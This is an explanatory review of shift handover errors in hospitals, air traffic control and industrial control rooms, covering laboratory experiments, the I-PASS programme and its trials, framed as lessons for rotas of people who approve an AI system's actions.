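# Shift Handover Errors in Hospitals, Air Traffic Control and Plant Control Rooms

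## What a shift handover is and why its errors are measured

If people must approve an AI system's consequential actions around the clock, they have to take turns, and every change of approver is a shift handover. An approver is a person whose consent the system must have before it carries out a given action. A handover is the transfer of information and responsibility from the person leaving duty (the outgoing person) to the person taking over (the incoming person). American hospitals call it a "handoff". A post staffed in eight-hour shifts has 1,095 handovers a year, so a small loss at each one can add up. Hospitals, air traffic control and plant control rooms have handed over shifts for decades, and researchers and accident investigators there have tried to measure what is lost and what harm follows.

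The person taking over a shift usually knows less about the work in hand than the person leaving. The extra errors or harm that come from the replacement are the continuity cost. The extra errors or harm that come from keeping the same person on duty for longer are the fatigue cost. In UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010), Vineet Arora, a doctor who studies handovers, described the choice for hospitals as one between a tired physician who knows the patient and a rested one who may not. Anyone who draws up a rota for approvers will face the same choice.

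A handover interrupts continuity, but it can also bring benefits, which in principle could outweigh the harm. In *Conceptualizing handover strategies at change of shift in the emergency department* (2008), Lawrence, Tomolo and colleagues point out that a handover brings a fresh pair of eyes, which may avert or limit harm. In *From Communications to Shared Functional Representations Analysis. An Application to Shift Changeover*, Grusenmeyer analysed operators' conversations at a paper mill and a nuclear plant and found that the outgoing and incoming operators also solved problems together while they talked.

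### Information and responsibility

Definitions of handover differ over whether the essential part is the transfer of information or the transfer of responsibility. The 2005 definition from the Australian Council for Safety and Quality in Health Care, adopted in *An Evidence-Based, Nursing Handover Standard for a Multisite Public Hospital in Switzerland*, mentions only the transfer of professional responsibility and accountability for a patient's care. Cohen's definition, used in *What every intensivist should know about handovers in the intensive care unit*, describes an exchange of information accompanied by a change of control or responsibility. *The influence of nursing handover on nurses' mental health* (2025) includes both transfers.

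Responsibility and information can pass separately. Responsibility tends to pass at a set time, so a doctor whose shift starts at eight answers for the ward from then on, whether or not anyone has briefed her. *Patient handoffs and multi-specialty trainee perspectives across an institution* (2023) quotes a trainee doctor who recalled a handover that left out a patient's code status, the instruction on whether to attempt resuscitation, and the confusion when that patient became unstable overnight. Whoever was on duty had to decide what to do without knowing the code status.

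Someone can hear information in a handover without taking on a duty to act on it. Lawrence and colleagues noticed that other emergency department staff overhear handovers and can sometimes correct a mistake, though they are not responsible for the patient. It is more dangerous when the incoming doctor hears information this way. If the outgoing doctor mentions a pending blood test and the incoming doctor takes it as background, each assumes that the other will look up the result.

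Some organisations split the handover into a discussion and a formal transfer of duties. Under DOE (1993), a US Department of Energy standard, the two people first discuss everything about the work station until both are confident in the exchange. They then formally transfer duties, which ends one person's responsibility and starts the other's. Air traffic services use a position relief briefing, a recorded verbal briefing that one controller gives another when they change places. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the two flight service specialists equally responsible for the briefing's completeness and accuracy. A poor handover could also be dangerous when a person approves an AI system's actions. An approver might start her shift with the power to let the system delete a set of records, without being told that her predecessor refused the same request an hour earlier, or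 why.

### The four phases of a shift change

In 1995 Grusenmeyer divided the shift change into four phases: end of shift, arrival, meeting and taking post. At the end of the shift, the outgoing person closes off tasks and works out what the successor needs to know. On arrival, the incoming person begins to pick up the state of the workplace, often before anyone speaks. In the meeting, the two talk. On taking post, the incoming person assumes control and starts to find out whether the briefing matches the work. Durso later applied these phases to air traffic control in *The cooperative shift change*.

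*Managing perturbations during handover meetings* describes a morning meeting on a hospital ward where the phases did not follow one another neatly. Two outgoing nurses were updating patient files before a handover due at seven. For about five minutes nurses and doctors came in and out, discussing other things, and one of the outgoing nurses complained that nobody was coming. Those present then read files while they waited for a late colleague, until an outgoing nurse and another participant opened the meeting.

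The last phase of a ward handover can take all night. In *Answering questions on call*, McSweeney and colleagues (2013) followed 15 interns (first-year doctors in training) at Boston Children's Hospital after the evening handover. Nurses, parents and others asked each intern 2.6 questions an hour, and the interns drew on the handover for about a third of their answers.

Good handovers also start early. The emergency doctors whom Lawrence and colleagues watched tried to have fewer patients to hand over. Before the shift ended, they pressed for transfers to the wards and chased laboratory results so that cases were closed or nearly closed. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) counts preparation by outgoing staff as the first of three elements of a handover, followed by the exchange itself and cross-checking by incoming staff as they take over.

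Real handovers often skip parts of this. Adamson, Lardner and Miller (1995), in *Safe Communication at Shift Handover*, observed fifteen handovers, lasting one to eleven minutes, at a British oil refinery. They saw no sign of preparation in a fifth of them, and only one person took notes, though every incoming operator read back through the earlier logs afterwards. No handover included all the safe behaviours on their list. They saw no misunderstandings, but an observer who hears only the conversation is unlikely to notice what the outgoing operator forgot to mention.

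### How information fails to pass

Adamson and colleagues argue that listeners build meaning from the words and from what they already know, rather than receiving it intact from the speaker. Misunderstanding is therefore normal in conversation, and speakers repair it as they go. Repair takes effort and feedback, and a written log allows no immediate feedback.

The simplest failure is that nobody records or mentions the item. Patterson (2004) describes the case of Willie King, whose surgeons in Tampa amputated the wrong leg in 1995. A clerk had entered the wrong leg for the operation, and one surgery nurse did not pass this on to the next at handover. That omission was one of several contributing factors. Familiarity encourages such omissions. Staff quoted in *Patient handoff from the perspective of nursing teams in hemodialysis units* (2025) thought it unnecessary to pass everything on because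 they saw the same patients all the time. Yet one of them described a case in which nobody had told the second-shift technician that a patient was not to have heparin, a drug that prevents clotting.

An item in the record can also go unread. The interns at Boston Children's Hospital credited the written handover with 7.3% of their answers and the spoken one with 25.3%. The 7.3% figure probably understates the value of the written handover, since the observer saw interns look at it for 21% of the questions.

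Rewording is harder to catch. *What every intensivist should know* lists corruption of information as well as omission. In a log, for example, "pump probably isolated" on one page can become "pump isolated" on the next, which removes the doubt. One defence is read-back, in which the incoming person restates what they were told so that the outgoing person can correct it. Lawrence and colleagues saw no complete read-back in their emergency department, only some checking of facts.

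Misunderstanding is the failure the two people are least likely to notice. In *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010) asked outgoing interns at a Chicago children's hospital to predict what their successors would name as the important points about each patient, and then asked the successors. For 60% of patients, the most important point had not got across, although the outgoing intern believed it had. Both sides rated the handovers highly. Tasks to be done got across 65% of the time and plain facts about the patient 38%. The measure is strict, because it counts a failure when an incoming intern heard a point but thought it minor. But the conditions were good. The interns met under supervision in a room set aside for handovers, and had the written notes in front of them when questioned.

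A misunderstanding can also last beyond one shift. Wilkinson and Lardner (2012), in *Pass It On! Revisiting Shift Handover After Buncefield*, note that on twelve-hour rotas the same two operators often relieve each other, which helps continuity. But if one briefs the other wrongly, he may hear the same mistake repeated, uncorrected, when he returns to take over.

Lastly, information can be correct at handover but out of date by the time someone needs it. The Boston interns were asked at night, for example, what a patient's x-ray had shown, and a note written before the result came in could not have included it. Offshore oil workers face an extreme form of this problem because most return after two or three weeks away.

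Managers can predict the conditions that make all five failures more likely or more harmful. Adamson and colleagues argue that a brief, one-way message is enough when both people already share an accurate idea of the plant, but that feedback becomes crucial when the plant is behaving abnormally, when one of them has been away for a long time, or when an experienced operator hands over to a novice. Wilkinson and Lardner also include maintenance that continues across a shift change and safety systems that are out of action.

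### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers learn about handover errors from experiments, error records and accident inquiries. In an experiment, they control who hands over to whom and by what method, so they can attribute differences in results to the method. In *Effective Shift Handover*, Plocher, Yin and colleagues had ten pairs of refinery operators in Durban shut down a simulated distillation unit, hand over, and start it up again. Each pair did this once with the refinery's ordinary logbook and once with a logbook built around a checklist. Using the checklist made the handover structured, meaning that it followed a fixed list of items and steps.

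Incoming operators recalled 51% of the key items with the checklist and 42% without it. The researchers used recall as a sign of situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. They put the probability of a difference that large arising by chance at 0.12, which is too high to settle whether the checklist helped. Every pair also used the ordinary logbook first, so whatever the operators learned in the first round helped their checklist results in the second. An industrial consortium led by Honeywell, whose software ran both logbooks, sponsored the study. Even a flawless version of this experiment could show only what operators remember on a simulator, not how many accidents a better logbook prevents.

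Error records come from real work and often cover more cases than any laboratory study could. Hospital researchers, for instance, search patients' records for preventable adverse events, meaning harm to a patient caused by an error in care. Records can also show effects that nobody would think to test in an experiment. *Human Performance Analysis of Processes for Retrieving Beidou Satellite Navigation System* (2020), on breakdowns of the Chinese satellite navigation service, reports that operators took longer to restart the service when the fault fell during a shift handover. Their first judgement of the fault took about three minutes on average and was no slower during a handover. The paper's explanation is that operators can put a handover aside for three minutes, but not for the nearly one hour that a restart takes. That may be right, but nobody assigned the faults to handover periods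 at random, and if shifts changed at hours when the staff were tired, fatigue would produce the same pattern.

Ross, in *Shift Handover*, suspects that accident reports understate communication failures because investigators do not always look closely at communication. He has a commercial interest in this claim because he works for a company that sells electronic logbooks, but it is plausible.

An accident inquiry can trace where a piece of information was lost between the person who had it and the person who needed it. HSE cites two such cases. At Sellafield in 1983, a communication failure between shifts led to the discharge of highly radioactive liquor into the sea, and the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster named a failure at shift handover among many causes. Inquiries cannot establish how often such errors cause harm, because nobody investigates a careless handover after which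 nothing happens. Research on handover in plant control rooms still relies heavily on inquiries. Wilkinson and Lardner found little original research on the subject since a study Lardner completed in 1992.

### Reading the numbers

Exposure is one of four statistical terms that come up in almost every study of handovers. It is the amount of working time or activity over which errors are counted, and without it the count can't be turned into a rate. For example, when the FAA reports that a larger share of controllers' errors happens early in a spell on position, the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many spells last long enough to have a late part.

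Confounding occurs when a third factor makes both the handover and the harm more likely. A long operation is the standard example, because there is more time for the surgical team to change staff and for the patient to be harmed.

Relative risk is the proportion of people harmed in one group divided by the proportion harmed in another. If 2 in 100 patients are harmed without a handover and 4 in 100 are harmed with one, the relative risk is 2.

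The odds ratio makes the same comparison using odds, the number harmed divided by the number unharmed. It is close to the relative risk when harm is rare, and here it would be 2.04. The two differ more when harm is common. If 30 in 100 come to harm in one group and 60 in 100 in the other, the relative risk is still 2 but the odds ratio is 3.5, and a reader who mistakes the odds ratio for the relative risk will greatly overestimate the danger.

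## Laboratory experiments on how much information survives a handover

Experimenters who invent the work for a handover have a full list of what the outgoing person knew, so they can measure exactly how much of it the incoming person received. Nobody has such a list on a real ward or in a real control room. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center used an invented repair job to count the mistakes that followed different kinds of handover. Another team invented hospital patients and counted how many facts about them survived five handovers in a row.

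### The NASA bolt experiment

In 1991 a Continental Express aircraft crashed near Eagle Lake, Texas, killing all 14 people on board. The night before, maintenance staff had removed a row of fasteners from the tail and nobody had put them back. US investigators found that staff might have noticed the missing fasteners if the two shifts had followed the handover procedures. *Passing the Baton*, by Parke, Hobbs and Kanki, cites this crash and describes a laboratory task with a similar risk, because one person removes a part and another has to fit its replacement.

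Each room held eight large bolts in four pairs, and each bolt carried between five and eight nuts and washers in a set order. About a quarter of these parts had red paint on the inner face to represent corrosion, which was visible only after a worker took the part off. The worker then looked up the part in a 32-page manual, found the replacement in a bin and put it aside for approval. The matching part on the paired bolt also needed replacing. Approval came only between shifts, so nobody could finish a repair in one shift. Parke and colleagues took the idea for the task from the psychologist James Reason, who observed that there is one way to take eight nuts off a bolt and more than 40,000 ways to put them back in the wrong order.

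The researchers paid 50 people, recruited through a job-listings website, to work in ten groups of five. Each shift lasted ten minutes. The outgoing person then had five minutes to prepare or give a handover before moving to another room and taking over a job that someone else had left unfinished. Each room had its own handover method, and every member of a group worked in every room. At the end, the researchers counted the faulty bolts, which were those that someone had worked on and left with parts missing, wrong or out of order.

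| Handover method | What the outgoing person could leave | Mean faulty bolts out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | Written notes | 6.2 |
| No notes | Only the arrangement of parts on the bench | 4.8 |
| Audio | Written notes and a voice recording | 4.0 |
| Video | Written notes and a video with sound | 3.6 |
| Face to face | Written notes and a conversation | 3.5 |

Handover on paper alone led to significantly more faulty bolts than audio, video or face-to-face handover. The difference between paper alone and no notes was not significant. Audio and video did slightly worse than conversation, but chance could easily explain the differences. Because all five members of a group worked on each set of bolts, these comparisons rest on ten groups rather than fifty individuals. An experiment this small could easily miss a real difference of half a bolt.

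People in the paper-alone room used the full five minutes for writing, and their notes averaged 390 words and diagrams, against 243 to 265 in the rooms where people also spoke. Yet the longer notes were associated with more faulty bolts. Parke and colleagues think that the recordings captured some of what people convey in person, such as tone of voice and how sure the speaker is. A simpler possibility is that someone who both hears and reads an account can check one version against the other. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because nobody received speech without notes. Longer notes also take longer to read, which may have left the incoming person less time to work.

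Parke and colleagues intended the no-notes room as a baseline and expected it to do worse. They concluded that people had communicated another way, by placing parts on the bench so that the next person could see how far the job had got. Parts on a bench also have an advantage over a note, because they always match the actual state of the work. But the error count may make this room look better than it was. Only bolts that someone had worked on could count as faulty, so people who were unsure what to do and touched fewer bolts would have made fewer errors. Parke and colleagues do not report how many bolts each group handled, so the groups' error rates per bolt cannot be compared.

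The participants seem not to have noticed how poorly handovers on paper alone worked. They found these significantly easier to receive than handovers with an audio recording, although the audio rooms ended with about a third fewer faulty bolts. The interns in Chicago who overestimated their own handovers made a similar misjudgement. When Parke and colleagues asked participants which method they would choose for a high-risk industry, they ranked face-to-face handover first and video second, with no significant difference between audio and paper alone.

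### Who asks the questions

In the face-to-face room, the incoming person asked an average of 3.7 questions per handover and the outgoing person asked 1.0. The outgoing person can ask questions to check whether the incoming person has understood. Parke and colleagues suggest training the outgoing person to ask more of these questions and the incoming person to use read-back.

The figures suggest that people rarely check understanding unless someone requires it, even when they have time set aside to talk. The experiment did not test whether read-back would have prevented faults. The questions people thought of asking brought no measurable benefit, since a recording, which nobody can question, worked about as well as a conversation. I-PASS, a structured handover programme for hospital wards, requires the check by combining speech and writing with read-back.

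Trained staff also tend to skip read-back. Maughan and colleagues watched more than a hundred handovers between emergency doctors, covering almost 1,000 patients. Incoming doctors asked questions in about 40% of the handovers and repeated details back in 6%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Psst! Pass it on…How a kid's game can mold good handoffs* (2011). Surgical trainees reported using read-back more often in a survey, *Patient handoffs among general surgery residents in Saudi Arabia*. Of the 77 who answered, 14% said they always used it and 35% said most of the time. The gap may reflect real differences between hospitals, but people also overstate good habits in questionnaires.

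### Five handovers in a row

Pothier and colleagues (2005) measured how much information survived, rather than mistakes in the work as the bolt experiment did. They invented 12 patients and passed their details through five consecutive simulated nursing handovers, using speech alone, speech with note-taking, or speech with a printed sheet that already held the patients' information. Wong, Yee and Turner (2008), in a review for the Australian health authorities titled *A Structured Evidence-based Literature Review regarding the Effectiveness of Improvement Interventions*, put the number of facts at 21 per patient, which makes 252 in all.

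According to *Handoffs* (2008), a chapter in a handbook from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, speech alone kept between 0% and 26% of the facts over the five handovers, with nothing left after three. Speech with note-taking kept between 31% and 58%, with 31% left after all five. With the printed sheet, retention stayed between 96% and 100%.

In the speech-only chain, people also passed on false information. This may be worse than an omission, because an incoming nurse can look for information she notices is missing but has no reason to check a false statement. AHRQ reports no false information with the other two methods, although Wong and colleagues describe some wrong additions with note-taking.

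Bhabra, Pothier and colleagues published a similar experiment in 2007. They randomly assigned hospital doctors to the same three methods, with 12 invented patients and 20 facts about each. After five handovers, 2.5% of the facts survived with speech alone, 85% with note-taking and 99% with the typed sheet. The results for speech alone and the typed sheet were close to those from 2005, but the 2005 figure for note-taking was 31%. People evidently differ a great deal in what they write down, so neither note-taking figure can serve as a general estimate.

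People retain little of what they hear even without a long chain of handovers. In another study that AHRQ describes, nurses recalled between 20% and 34% of the information in taped shift reports after a single hearing. The printed sheet's success is less impressive because everyone in the chain had the complete information on paper and needed to remember little. Bhabra and colleagues recognised that the method works only if someone keeps the sheet correct.

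### How losses compound

If 90% of the items survive each handover, 81% remain after two handovers, 73% after three, 66% after four and 59% after five. In general, if a fraction *r* survives each handover, *r*ⁿ remains after *n* handovers. At a post staffed in eight-hour shifts, five handovers happen in less than two days. Parke and colleagues mention that twelve to fifteen shifts sometimes work on a single aircraft fault. Twelve shifts have eleven handovers between them, which at 90% each would leave 31%.

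If the same share of information survived each of the five handovers, the 31% that survived note-taking in the 2005 experiment corresponds to keeping 79% each time, and the 85% in the 2007 experiment corresponds to keeping 97%. This difference would be hard to notice at one shift change but becomes very large after five.

This calculation rests on two assumptions. One is that losses are independent, so every item has the same chance of surviving each handover. Real losses probably cluster, because people drop what seems minor or is hard to remember. An item that survives the first handover is then more likely than average to survive the next, and the total falls more slowly than the formula predicts. The 2005 note-takers may be an example. If they had 58% of the facts after the first handover and 31% after the fifth, the first handover lost 42% and each later one lost, on average, only about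 one in seven of the remaining facts.

The other assumption is that nobody recovers a lost item from other records. Suppose instead that a complete record stays available, and that each incoming person finds in it half of whatever the briefing left out. The first incoming person then starts with 95% of the items and the fifth with 91%, and the share stays at about that level after that. The losses stop accumulating because each person can go back to the source instead of relying only on what earlier people passed on. For people who approve an AI system's actions, that source could be a log of earlier requests and decisions, with the reasons.

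Much of what people say at a handover could go into such a record. Wong and colleagues report that only 5.9% of the content of 23 taped nursing handovers on an Australian ward had no place in an existing document. But staff often leave the record incomplete. *Always Connect*, from Toronto's Sunnybrook hospital, describes 141 cases in which trainee doctors reported on the night's events. They left 40% of the clinically important issues out of the handover, and for 86% of the issues they wrote nothing in the patient's record. PSNet's *Nursing handovers as resilient points of care* (2015) reports that, in 200 nurse handovers, nearly half of the patients' files had missing documentation and 23% of cases had dosage discrepancies.

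A written record can also preserve mistakes. Arora and colleagues compared trainee doctors' handover notes with the medication charts of 165 patients. The notes disagreed with 27% of the chart entries, and 63% of the errors lasted beyond the first day. So the recovery rate of one half in the example is optimistic for some workplaces.

### How far small simulations generalise

Information loss in these experiments could be greater or smaller than in real work. The people who repaired NASA's bolts were new to the job and had only a short practice session, whereas an experienced operator can fill in much of what a colleague leaves unsaid, as Adamson and colleagues argued about shared knowledge of a plant. Invented patients are also harder to remember than real ones, whom a nurse may have looked after the day before and can go and see. But the bolt workers had five minutes of handover for every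 ten minutes of work, while hospital staff are often interrupted. AHRQ cites one study that found about 11 interruptions an hour in the conversations of doctors and nurses, and another that found 15.

Nothing happened to the invented patients between handovers, so all the information stayed equally relevant. On a real ward, yesterday's temperature may no longer matter, and a good handover leaves it out. The experimenters also gave every fact the same weight in scoring. A nurse who forgot fifty routine readings but remembered that a patient must not have heparin would have scored badly, even though the patient would have been safe.

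For that reason, a retention percentage is a poor guide to harm. Ye and colleagues studied doctors' handovers in three Australian emergency departments and found that required information was missing in 15.4% of cases. Doctors reported a bad effect on patient care in 30.3% of those, or about one case in twenty overall. The effects were mainly repeated assessments and delays. The doctors reported no adverse medical events, though their reports would not include harm that nobody connected with the handover.

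The ranking of methods probably carries over to real work better than the percentages do. The NASA team saw fewer faults when it added speech to written handovers, and Pothier and colleagues found that more facts survived when spoken handovers were supported by paper. Although the tasks were very different, both experiments support using speech and paper together. Studies of real work offer some support too. Parke and colleagues cite a study of aircraft maintenance in which face-to-face handovers with written support led to fewer errors than written handovers with a supervisor relaying the spoken part. Maughan and colleagues watched emergency doctors and found that those who took notes or consulted the electronic record while taking over made fewer errors. But the doctors chose whether to do so, and the careful ones may have made fewer errors anyway.

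## I-PASS, a structured handover programme for hospital wards

I-PASS requires a spoken handover, written notes and a read-back for every patient. Researchers have tried to find out whether it reduces harm to patients, which matters more to a hospital than how many facts are passed on in a laboratory experiment. According to Harvard Medical School, the paediatricians Christopher Landrigan and Amy Starmer created the programme because trainee doctors learned strict formats for taking a patient's history and presenting cases on ward rounds, but had almost none for shift changes.

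### The five elements

I-PASS stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. AHRQ's *Tool*, a guide for hospital staff, lists what belongs under each heading.

The outgoing doctor first classes the patient as stable, unstable or a "watcher", meaning someone who might get worse, so that an incoming doctor with many patients knows which ones need the most attention. The patient summary covers why the patient came in, what has happened since, and the current assessment and plan. The action list gives each task a time and an owner. Under situation awareness and contingency plans, the outgoing doctor explains what might go wrong and what to do about it. The incoming doctor then summarises the handover, asks questions and restates the main tasks.

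Here is an invented handover of a four-year-old girl at seven in the evening.

| Element | What the doctors say |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | "Maya is a watcher." |
| Patient summary | "She's four and has asthma. She came in at ten this morning, wheezing badly after two days of a cold. She needed salbutamol to open her airways every hour until two o'clock, and now has it every three hours. She's also on steroids and a litre of oxygen a minute. Her breathing is easier, and we hope to space out the salbutamol overnight." |
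| Action list | "At nine, please listen to her chest and decide whether she can go to every four hours. By ten, please look up her potassium, because salbutamol can lower it." |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | "This morning she got much worse within half an hour. If she needs salbutamol more than every two hours, or more than two litres of oxygen, call the senior doctor and intensive care straight away. If her potassium is low, ask the senior doctor about replacing it." |
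| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor replies: "So Maya is a watcher with asthma, on salbutamol every four hours. I'll listen to her chest at nine and check her potassium by ten. If she needs salbutamol more than every two hours, or more than two litres of oxygen, I'll call the senior doctor and intensive care." |

The incoming doctor has made a mistake. Maya has salbutamol every three hours, and the change to every four depends on how her chest sounds at nine. Because the incoming doctor said this aloud, the outgoing doctor can correct it before leaving.

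### Training, forms and supervision

The mnemonic is one of seven parts of the programme that Starmer and colleagues (2014) tested in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*. Three others taught trainee doctors the method through a two-hour workshop on teamwork and handover, an hour of role-play and a computer module. The remaining three were meant to keep the trainees using it. Senior doctors received their own training, they watched handovers and gave feedback using observation forms, and each hospital ran a campaign with a logo and posters.

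The researchers also wanted a standard printed sheet to reinforce the training. They had little research on what a good sheet should contain, so they first checked what the participating hospitals' sheets already included, as *Variation in Printed Handoff Documents* describes. An expert panel then made recommendations. Seven hospitals built the I-PASS form into their electronic records and two used word-processing software. Each hospital logged how it was carrying out the programme, and the study team reviewed these logs regularly.

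### The nine-hospital study

Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS at nine paediatric residency programmes, which train children's doctors in hospitals, in the United States and Canada between January 2011 and May 2013. None had a standard handover method beforehand, and the study excluded intensive care units. At each hospital the researchers counted errors for six months, introduced I-PASS over the next six, and then counted errors for another six. The two counts covered the same months of the year so that seasonal differences in illness or in the trainees' experience would not distort the comparison. They included 10,740 admissions, 5,516 before I-PASS and 5,224 after.

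Five days a week, a research nurse at each hospital looked for errors by reading all the records and orders on the ward. The nurse also collected formal incident reports, asked ward nurses about errors, and gathered the surveys that trainees filled in after their shifts. Trainees returned 93% of these surveys in both periods.

Two doctors then classified each suspected incident without knowing whether it had happened before or after I-PASS. They first decided whether it was an adverse event (harm from medical care), an error that did no harm, or neither. They then decided whether each adverse event was preventable, meaning that an error had caused it. They agreed on 70% of the first judgements (kappa 0.47) and 72% of the second (kappa 0.44). Kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance, and a value of 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was only moderate, but inconsistent judgements by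 reviewers who do not know the period are more likely to blur a real difference than to create a false one.

| Events per 100 admissions | Before I-PASS | After I-PASS |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Near misses and harmless errors | 19.7 | 15.5 |
| Adverse events not caused by an error | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |
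| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Errors in history-taking or examination | 0.8 | 0 |
| Other errors, including those of several kinds | 4.3 | 2.0 |

Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%. If I-PASS caused the whole fall in adverse events, it prevented about one harmful error for every 70 admissions. Medication errors, almost half of all errors at the start, fell only slightly, and that fall could be due to chance. Diagnostic errors fell by more than a third, which makes sense if a better briefing helps the doctor on duty understand what is wrong with a patient.

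Handovers averaged 2.4 minutes per patient before I-PASS and 2.5 minutes after, a difference that chance could easily explain. Research assistants also followed trainees for a total of 8,128 hours and timed what they did. Trainees spent 11.8% of their time with patients and families before I-PASS and 12.5% after, and their time at the computer hardly changed.

Error rates at the start ranged from 10.8 to 56.3 per 100 admissions across the nine hospitals. Errors fell significantly at six of them. At the two hospitals with the highest starting rates, they fell from 54.0 to 29.8 and from 56.3 to 39.8. The rate at the hospital with the most admissions rose from 22.1 to 26.0, although chance might explain the rise, and the other two hospitals had no significant change.

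The two hospitals with the highest error rates contributed a large part of the overall improvement. At the other seven combined, errors fell from 17.3 to 15.1 per 100 admissions, or 13%. That is still more than chance would readily produce, but a hospital whose error rate is already low should probably expect a smaller reduction than the overall figure.

### Did I-PASS cause the improvement?

Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot prove that I-PASS made patients safer. They compared each hospital before and after it introduced I-PASS, with no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as usual over the same period. Anything else that made the wards safer in the meantime would look like an effect of I-PASS, an objection that Tam, Nijjar and colleagues (2018) make in *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward*. The hospitals introduced I-PASS in three waves,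 which makes a single outside event a less likely explanation but would not rule out a gradual improvement across all of them.

The research nurses are another possible source of bias, because they knew which period they were working in. A nurse who expected I-PASS to work might have flagged fewer doubtful incidents, and the two doctors could judge only the incidents that reached them. Errors in history-taking and examination fell from 43 to zero across nine hospitals. Better handovers could have prevented some of these errors but probably not all of them, so a change in how people recorded or labelled errors seems more likely. Errors still fell by 21% without this category, so this category cannot account for the main result.

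Starmer and colleagues give three reasons for crediting the programme. The first is that handovers improved, which would explain how the programme reduced errors. They checked written handovers for nine items and recordings of spoken ones for five, including read-back, and all 14 became more common. But handovers also improved significantly at the three hospitals where errors did not fall significantly.

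Their second reason is that the rate of adverse events not caused by an error stayed about the same. If the nurses had searched less thoroughly after I-PASS, they should have found fewer of these events too. But there were only about 300 of them in the two periods combined, so chance could have hidden a fall of about a fifth.

The third reason is that handovers improved at all the hospitals and errors fell at most of them. Six hospitals are unlikely to have all made some other effective change at the same time. However, all six had staff who had volunteered for a study of handover errors, and their interest in the subject might have made them more careful in other ways.

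The study also cannot show which parts of the programme mattered, because every hospital introduced all seven together. A hospital that prints the mnemonic on a card but skips the workshops and observation cannot expect the same results. I-PASS probably caused some of the fall in errors, but the study does not establish how much.

### Thirty-two more hospitals

Landrigan acknowledges in *I-PASS Reduces Harm and Improves Communication* that the developers of I-PASS worked at the hospitals in the earlier studies, where staff knew the programme well and were enthusiastic about it. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) reports on 32 other teams that introduced it between 2015 and 2017. The researchers chose 20 academic and 12 community hospitals from 80 applicants. Sixteen of the teams worked in adult internal medicine,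 13 in paediatrics and three in other specialties. The hospitals paid their own staff, but doctors with experience of I-PASS coached the teams for 18 months.

Senior doctors observed handovers and judged whether the trainees usually or always covered all five elements. With coaching, the proportion of spoken handovers that met this standard rose from 20% to 66%. The proportion of written ones rose from 10% to 74%. Observers rated the incoming doctor's synthesis as very good or excellent in 31% of cases before I-PASS and 83% afterwards.

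The researchers measured harm with a much weaker method than the nurses' searches of 2014. At the end of each spell on the ward, they asked trainees how many patients had come to harm because of a problem with a handover. Major harm fell from 1.7 to 0.9 events per person-year (a year of one trainee's work on the ward) and minor harm from 17.5 to 9.3, a fall of 47% in both.

These figures deserve less weight than the 2014 results. The trainees who reported the harm had also gone through the training, and decided for themselves whether a handover was to blame. Having just learned a better method, they may have been less inclined to blame it when something went wrong. Only 58.6% of the surveys came back. The starting rate for major harm comes from 245 surveys, each covering two to four weeks, so it probably rests on between 16 and 32 events. Starmer and colleagues may be right that bias from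 missing surveys could not plausibly explain so large a fall, but their argument does not address bias in the answers they did receive.

Many of these researchers also have a financial interest in I-PASS. Six of the paper's authors, including Starmer and Landrigan, declare that they own shares in the I-PASS Patient Safety Institute, a company that trains hospitals in handover methods. Three declare stock options, and ten have worked for the company as consultants. Harvard Medical School reports that Landrigan and Starmer co-founded the company, that it pays them both, and that Boston Children's Hospital owns a share of it. The company was working with about 50 hospitals when the results came out.

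Starmer and colleagues state that they designed the 32-hospital study before anyone had thought of the company, that the company played no part in the study, and that statisticians unconnected to it analysed the data. The 2014 study is also older than the company, and its materials were free to use. These facts make deliberate bias in the design unlikely. But the researchers had a stake in the programme by the time they wrote up the 32-hospital study, so evaluations by people without one are especially valuable.

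### Trials with a control group

Tam and colleagues tested a different structured handover at Vancouver General Hospital from January to April 2013. One senior trainee covered all 100 to 110 medical patients each night, and the daytime doctors handed over only those they were worried about. The researchers randomly assigned nine medical teams to the structured handover and nine to continue as usual. Doctors in the structured group had a 45-minute training session, a list of which patients to hand over, and a fixed time and quiet place for the handover. They used a mnemonic called SIGNOUT, which covers similar topics to I-PASS and ends with a prompt for questions.

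The training led the doctors to hand over 62.9 patients per 1,000 patient-nights, compared with 46.9 in the other teams. Their patients also received more tests and treatments overnight, perhaps because the night doctor was following instructions from the handover. The night doctors were no more satisfied with the handovers they received.

The researchers found no clear benefit for patients. They found errors in the care of 12 of the 250 patients handed over by trained teams (4.8%) and 8 of the 196 handed over by other teams (4.1%). Two of the errors in the trained teams' group harmed the patient, compared with three in the other group. Deaths and transfers to intensive care were also similar in the two groups.

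The trial was too small to contradict the 2014 study. Its results are compatible with the new method halving the number of errors or nearly tripling them. The researchers would have needed to review about 3,500 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 30% fall from an error rate of 4%. The comparison of errors was also not fully randomised, because the training changed which patients the doctors handed over. Even the trained teams handed over patients on only about 6% of patient-nights, whereas I-PASS covers every patient on the ward.

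In a randomised trial in Argentina, six paediatric intensive care units adopted a Spanish version of I-PASS between July 2018 and May 2019, one after another and in random order. The researchers could therefore compare units that had switched with units that had not yet done so, which Starmer and colleagues could not do in their 2014 study. Handovers included more of the required items after the change, but the rate of preventable adverse events was the same before and after, at 60.4 per 1,000 days in hospital. The data are compatible with anything from a 26% fall to a 34% rise, so they narrowly exclude a benefit as large as the 30% fall in the 2014 study. I-PASS might help more on ordinary wards, because intensive care staff watch their patients closely at all hours and may catch a mistake before it does harm.

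Tam and colleagues also cite a randomised trial of structured handover among trainee surgeons, which found no difference in deaths, errors or length of stay. By contrast, PSNet's *Meta-analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols* (2017), a summary of a study that pooled earlier research, reports better patient outcomes and more complete handovers. It also warns that structured handovers can take longer and that people still leave things out.

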